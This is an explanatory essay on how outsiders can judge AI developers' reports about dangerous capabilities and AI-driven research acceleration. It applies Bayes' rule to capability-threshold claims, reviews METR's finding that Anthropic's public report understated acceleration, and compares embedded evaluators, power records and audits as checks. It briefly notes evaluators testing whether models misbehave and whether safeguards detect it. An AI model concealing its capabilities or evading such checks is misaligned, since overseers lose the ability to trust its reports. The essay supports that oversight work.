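An outsider has to decide how much to believe what Anthropic tells investors about automated research, and what it tells safety reviewers. Courts and historians often treat a statement against the speaker's interest as stronger evidence than one that serves it. For example, a tenant who admits to breaking a window probably did it, but guilty and innocent tenants alike might deny it.

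A statement is evidence only to the extent that the speaker would have said something else if the facts were different. A tenant who damaged an apartment has reason to deny it, so the landlord learns little from a denial. The denial isn't evidence of guilt either, because an innocent tenant would also deny the damage.

Whether a statement serves an AI developer's interest can depend on the audience. Calling its model mediocre in a confidential filing to the European Commission can save a developer money, but saying so in a prospectus would lower its share price, so the claim is much more believable in the prospectus. OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra also served as advertising, which makes it slightly weaker evidence than if it had only hurt the company.

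### How far a report should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change an estimate. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. The developer then tests the model and reports that it has or hasn't reached the capability trigger. The outsider's new estimate should be

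chance after the report = (0.3 × A) / (0.3 × A + 0.7 × B)

where A is the chance that the developer would make this report if the model had the capability, and B is the chance that it would make the same report if the model lacked it. All the values below are illustrative, because nobody knows how often developers get such findings wrong.

If 300 of 1,000 models have the capability and the developer reports "not reached" for 40% of them, that makes 120 wrong reports. If it also reports "not reached" for 95% of the 700 models that lack the capability, that adds 665 correct ones. About 15% of the 785 "not reached" reports are therefore wrong. Such a report halves the outsider's estimate that a model has the capability, from 30% to about 15%, but 15% is still a lot if the capability is helping someone make a biological weapon.

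| The developer's report | Chance of it if the model has the capability | Chance of it if the model lacks it | Outsider's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not reached", after weak tests | 40% | 95% | 15% |
| "Not reached", after strong tests | 10% | 95% | 4% |
| "Reached", from a developer that wants proof | 60% | 5% | 84% |
| "Reached", from a developer that often declares as a precaution | 60% | 30% | 46% |

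A developer's statement that a model has reached a capability threshold is usually stronger evidence than a statement that it has not, because developers have an incentive not to report reaching one and would rarely do so for a harmless model. The statement is weaker evidence when the developer is acting as a precaution. For example, Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model was dangerous, so outsiders had less reason to conclude that it was.

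But a developer that declares capabilities as a precaution would probably also miss fewer dangerous models. If it said "reached" for 90% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones, that statement would raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous to 56%, and "not reached" would lower it to 6%. Its "reached" would be weaker evidence of danger than the same statement from a developer that waits for proof, but its "not reached" would be stronger evidence of safety.

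The 40% miss rate includes both honest mistakes and deliberate concealment. An outsider who only wants to know how dangerous the model is doesn't have to separate them, because a capability is equally dangerous whether it was missed through haste or hidden by a manager.

An outsider choosing a miss rate can look at how the developer tested. The rate should be lower when a report gives the number of attempts, the tools the model could use and the hours testers spent than when it gives only the conclusion. A motive to understate should raise the rate most when the developer could do so with little risk of being found out.

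### Why Claude can lead a quarter of the research without doubling its pace

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" refers to the fifth of six levels on a scale devised by Epoch AI, at which the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, at which the AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. None was fully autonomous. Anthropic derived the figures from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

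Anthropic hadn't declared that AI had doubled its rate of progress. It stated in its July system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model "does not cross our threshold for dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". In its September card for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

These statements are compatible because the 26% measures who does the work, while the threshold concerns how fast the models improve. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads goes ten times as fast as before, another 64% goes 1.5 times as fast, and the remaining 10% goes no faster. A project that used to take 100 days would take about 55, so research would go 1.8 times as fast. If the middle group went twice as fast instead, research would go 2.2 times as fast. The 26% figure is therefore consistent with a pace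 above or below the threshold. Progress also depends on steps that AI barely speeds up, such as waiting for a long training run to finish.

Neither statement was clearly against Anthropic's interest. The 26% supported its chief executive's call for a slower pace and would have impressed investors a month before the prospectus came out. Staying below the threshold spared the company extra duties under its own policy. So an outsider had good reason to want someone else to check both statements.

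Between August and October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It found the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but was very unsure of that number, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

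| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 45 times | Code contributed per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
| About 12 times | Employees' guesses at how much the best internal model raises their own productivity |
| 26% | Share of research and development work that Claude leads |
| 1.9 times | Growth of benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with growth before then |

The 12-fold figure comes from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. Strange Attractor's blog post *Measuring AI R&D Automation* summarizes a proposal for automation metrics and recommends using several together because none tracks automation perfectly.

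Whether 1.9 crosses the threshold depends on how the threshold is worded. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.7. But Anthropic's policy requires only that a doubled pace be *plausibly* due to AI, and 1.9 is too close to 2 for METR's data to show whether the threshold has been crossed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

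Estimates of growth also depend on the starting date. In the spring, Anthropic published estimates of the growth in its capability index up to Claude Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about them, reports that growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times, if the change began with Opus 4.5. If it began with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times. Only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the higher figure could be due to a single good model rather than a lasting change of pace.

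METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This finding is unusually good evidence of an understatement because METR had seen data that the public hadn't, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. A company determined to hide its pace would be unlikely to invite METR in, and some later differences have an innocent explanation. For example, METR got a higher speed-up than the 1.7 times given in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it included newer, unreleased models.

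Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, but Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding information it merely found awkward.

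### What outside checks can catch

| Check | Most likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate compute estimates | A large false figure that the developer didn't carry through to every input | Small undercounts, and work left out of both estimates |
| Power and chip records | A large undeclared training run | Which model the chips were training |
| Third-party testing | Abilities that the developer's weak tests missed | Models that the testers never receive |
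| Audits | Published results that differ from internal records | Weak tests that followed the developer's own rules |
| Evaluators inside the company | Unreleased models, and gaps between public and private reports | Anything outside the access they agreed |

Comparing a hardware estimate with a model estimate supported DeepSeek's compute figure, but DeepSeek supplied most of the inputs for both. Erben and colleagues list such comparisons as one way to verify declared training runs. The comparison is more convincing when the inputs come from different parties. For instance, a cloud provider could report the chip-hours while the developer reports the parameters and tokens. Heim and Koessler note that providers can confirm how much compute a customer used without revealing proprietary details.

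If a developer owns its data centre, an outsider can't check its compute claims with a cloud provider but may be able to check them against electricity use. On H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed and drawing 1.4 kilowatts each, a run of 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP would use about 10 gigawatt-hours. A run of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP would use 9.4, a difference too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in efficiency. A secret run ten times as large would use 100 gigawatt-hours. This would be hard to overlook at a 50-megawatt site, because it would take all the site's power for 12 weeks, but a one-gigawatt site uses that much in about four days. Power records are therefore least informative about the companies with the most compute.

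Third-party testing gives more direct evidence about capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, distinguishes outside assessments that confirm the developer's work from those that apply independent methods. In the Bayesian example, suppose an outside tester also finds nothing, using a test that would miss the capability 20% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. If the tester's mistakes are independent of the developer's, the estimated probability that the model has the capability falls from 15% to about 4%. It stays near 15% if the tester repeats the developer's weak test.

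Checking a developer's work can still expose a bad argument. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and didn't think the section adequately supported its conclusion. METR objected that the staff survey Anthropic cited was too small and poorly framed to provide much evidence. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before it could automate all of it. The report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, so an ordinary reader would have struggled to judge it.

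Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that developers often give outside evaluators limited access, limited information and little time, which makes the results less reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that even a good test may reveal little about what a model will do outside the test. An outside finding of "nothing dangerous" therefore also needs an estimate of how often such tests miss a real danger.

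### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator with such access could study models the company never releases and compare its public claims with what its staff tell each other.

Anthropic has gone further towards keeping the promise. By 15 October, six METR employees had desks, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover. METR doesn't accept payment for this kind of work, though developers give it free use of their models.

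The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Not knowing the design could hamper a check on training compute, because the standard formula requires the number of parameters the model uses. Anthropic says it will generally try to share design details when the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic also regards its computing power as a trade secret, so METR might learn a figure and be unable to publish it.

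Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. It will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic likens embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place in large banks, but admits the comparison isn't perfect. Unlike Anthropic, banks don't individually choose or pay their examiners.

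OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that staff from these organisations can see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. But Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that this is nothing like the access Altman promised. Apollo's engagement lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, and the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

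Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI selected, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI may withhold supporting evidence for security or commercial reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI won't confirm something an employee said, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

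The four OpenAI projects have little bearing on whether the company understates capabilities or compute, because they mainly examine whether its models misbehave and whether its safeguards would detect it. METR can run its own experiments on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and might discover an unexpected ability, but its task is to look for misaligned behaviour. At Anthropic, METR compared the company's published capability findings with its internal ones, but none of the OpenAI projects has that task.

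### The White House accord's auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

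In early December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord.

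The accord's audits, like those Illinois will require, could expose a false safety report. But the accord sets no single testing method and appoints no common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. One company's auditor might run new tests while another's only confirms that the company ran its own, so customers would have trouble comparing two clean audits. The accord's published terms also don't call for auditors to verify training compute.

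### When suspicion can't lose

A person who distrusts a developer can interpret silence, or a statement that a model has not reached a threshold, as concealment, and a statement that it has as advertising. Someone who reasons this way would be suspicious whatever the developer said, so they can't count the developer's response as evidence for their suspicion.

Under Bayes' rule, an outsider who would raise their estimate after a low report must lower it after a high one, because the possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must average to the original. In the first version of the example, the developer reports "not reached" 78.5% of the time, which lowers the estimate to 15%, and "reached" 21.5% of the time, which raises it to 84%. The weighted average is 30%, the outsider's original estimate.

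Most low figures may be true even if some developers cheat. Suppose that 20 of 100 developers are over a compute threshold and 5 of those 20 report a figure below it. Regulators would receive 85 figures below the threshold, 80 of them accurate and 5 false. If they treated all 85 as concealment, they would accuse 16 innocent developers for every guilty one.

A fairer approach is to decide before an investigation which results would clear the developer, and to become less suspicious if the investigation finds them. A regulator might accept a low compute figure if it matched the cloud provider's chip-hours, or a low hacking score if an outside tester who gave the model ten attempts got a similar result. At Anthropic, METR found that the company's public report understated the acceleration, but it was also confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. The second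 finding counts against the suspicion that Anthropic was hiding a sudden jump in compute.
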